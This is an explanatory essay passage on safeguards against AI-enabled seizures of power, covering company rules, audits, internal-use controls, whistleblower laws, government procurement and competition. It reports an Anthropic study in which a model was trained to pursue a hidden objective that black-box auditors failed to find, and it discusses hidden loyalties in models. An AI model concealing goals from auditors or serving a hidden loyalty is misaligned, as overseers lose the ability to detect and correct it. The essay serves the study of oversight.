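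Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a published constitution (2026) that forbids them to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. The reasoning, which is close to that of *AI-Enabled Coups*, is that power grabs have always needed "many hands" and Claude should refuse to be one of them. If the training works, this restores the check that AI would otherwise remove. But Anthropic can change the rule, and a company may use versions of its models internally that lack the public versions' restrictions.

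#### Audits

The closest thing to a national audit requirement is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could cover who may use unreleased models, the most important control for preventing a small group from seizing power. But companies face no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and a promise made to the president offers little protection against a president who tries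 to seize power.

A good audit also requires more access than companies normally give. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, failed.

#### Control of internal use

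Stix and colleagues propose that companies decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, with tighter limits for stronger models. One team would monitor its use, and a separate board would have to approve each deployment. Companies would also share information about unreleased models with government agencies, perhaps in return for energy or help with security.

Regulators still concentrate on the late stages of an AI system's life, when it is already in use, according to an MIT mapping project cited in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026). California's SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the law defines a catastrophe as mass casualties or very large financial damage, so it would probably not cover a seizure of power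 without much bloodshed.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 also forbids developers to punish staff responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and it requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. These protections would be most useful against hidden loyalties, because an engineer who helped build one would know what outside tests could not detect. They would become less useful as companies replaced engineers with AI.

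#### Government use and shared access

Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. It also split its AI purchases in July 2025 among Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with contracts worth up to $200 million each. Buying from several suppliers protects the public only if the government tolerates suppliers that refuse its demands. Months later, in a dispute over Anthropic's contract, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

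MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, propose spreading power more widely still, by distributing data centres and key parts of the chip industry across democratic countries and keeping the best models available to many parties in each. They argue that this has to happen early, because whoever gains a decisive lead will have no reason to agree to it afterwards.

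### How likely is any of this?

Many people doubt that AI could replace officials and soldiers quickly enough to surprise anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations take decades to adopt important inventions and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A president who wanted an army of robots would need factories, testing and money from Congress, all in public view.

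Slow adoption of AI is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden military coup by machines. It is a weaker objection to a seizure of power through a company, because AI companies adopt their own products first. Stix and colleagues note that Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI would also be slow to protect themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological change in a decade while people think no faster than before, which they compare to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

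States can also use force, which no AI company can match. A government could arrest a chief executive or cut off a data centre's electricity, and the sanctions on Anthropic show how readily an administration will use milder measures. Katzke and Futerman add in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that foreign governments might attack a project that threatened to make them defenceless. These threats should deter a company's leaders if governments know what AI the company has, but they don't deter a head of state who already commands the force. Nationalising the companies would therefore shift the danger from their leaders to the head of state. Katzke and Futerman expect that an American state project to build superhuman AI would give its controllers so much power at home that it would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to defend.

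Competition between AI companies is probably the best protection at present. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have models of similar strength, so none could easily use its own against a world that had nothing comparable. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about countries: if AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, and only a very fast or sudden jump would give one a decisive lead. This protection therefore depends largely on whether AI research speeds itself up, as in the calculation above. The companies are also less independent than they look. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the November sale, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Google's existing shares carry almost no votes, so it cannot direct Anthropic, but it would gain from Anthropic's success.

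Concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and a claim that it will lead to one needs separate evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to catastrophe into stages in which people hand important decisions to AI, lose real influence over those decisions, lose any realistic way to regain it, and finally lose it permanently. Proof of the first stage does not prove the rest, since people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. For example, an army that uses AI to plan its supplies has reached only the first stage.

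Davidson and his co-authors could accept all of this and still want safeguards now, because after a seizure of power that nobody can reverse, it would be too late to act on the evidence. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution, so each one has to be weighed against its drawbacks. Audits and protection for whistleblowers impose a small enough burden to be worth having even if the scenario is very unlikely. Sharing the strongest models is harder to justify, because each additional group with unrestricted access could also misuse them, for example to attack computer networks or design weapons. Giving courts, legislators and outside auditors supervised access would reduce that risk, though the people supervising it would need oversight too.
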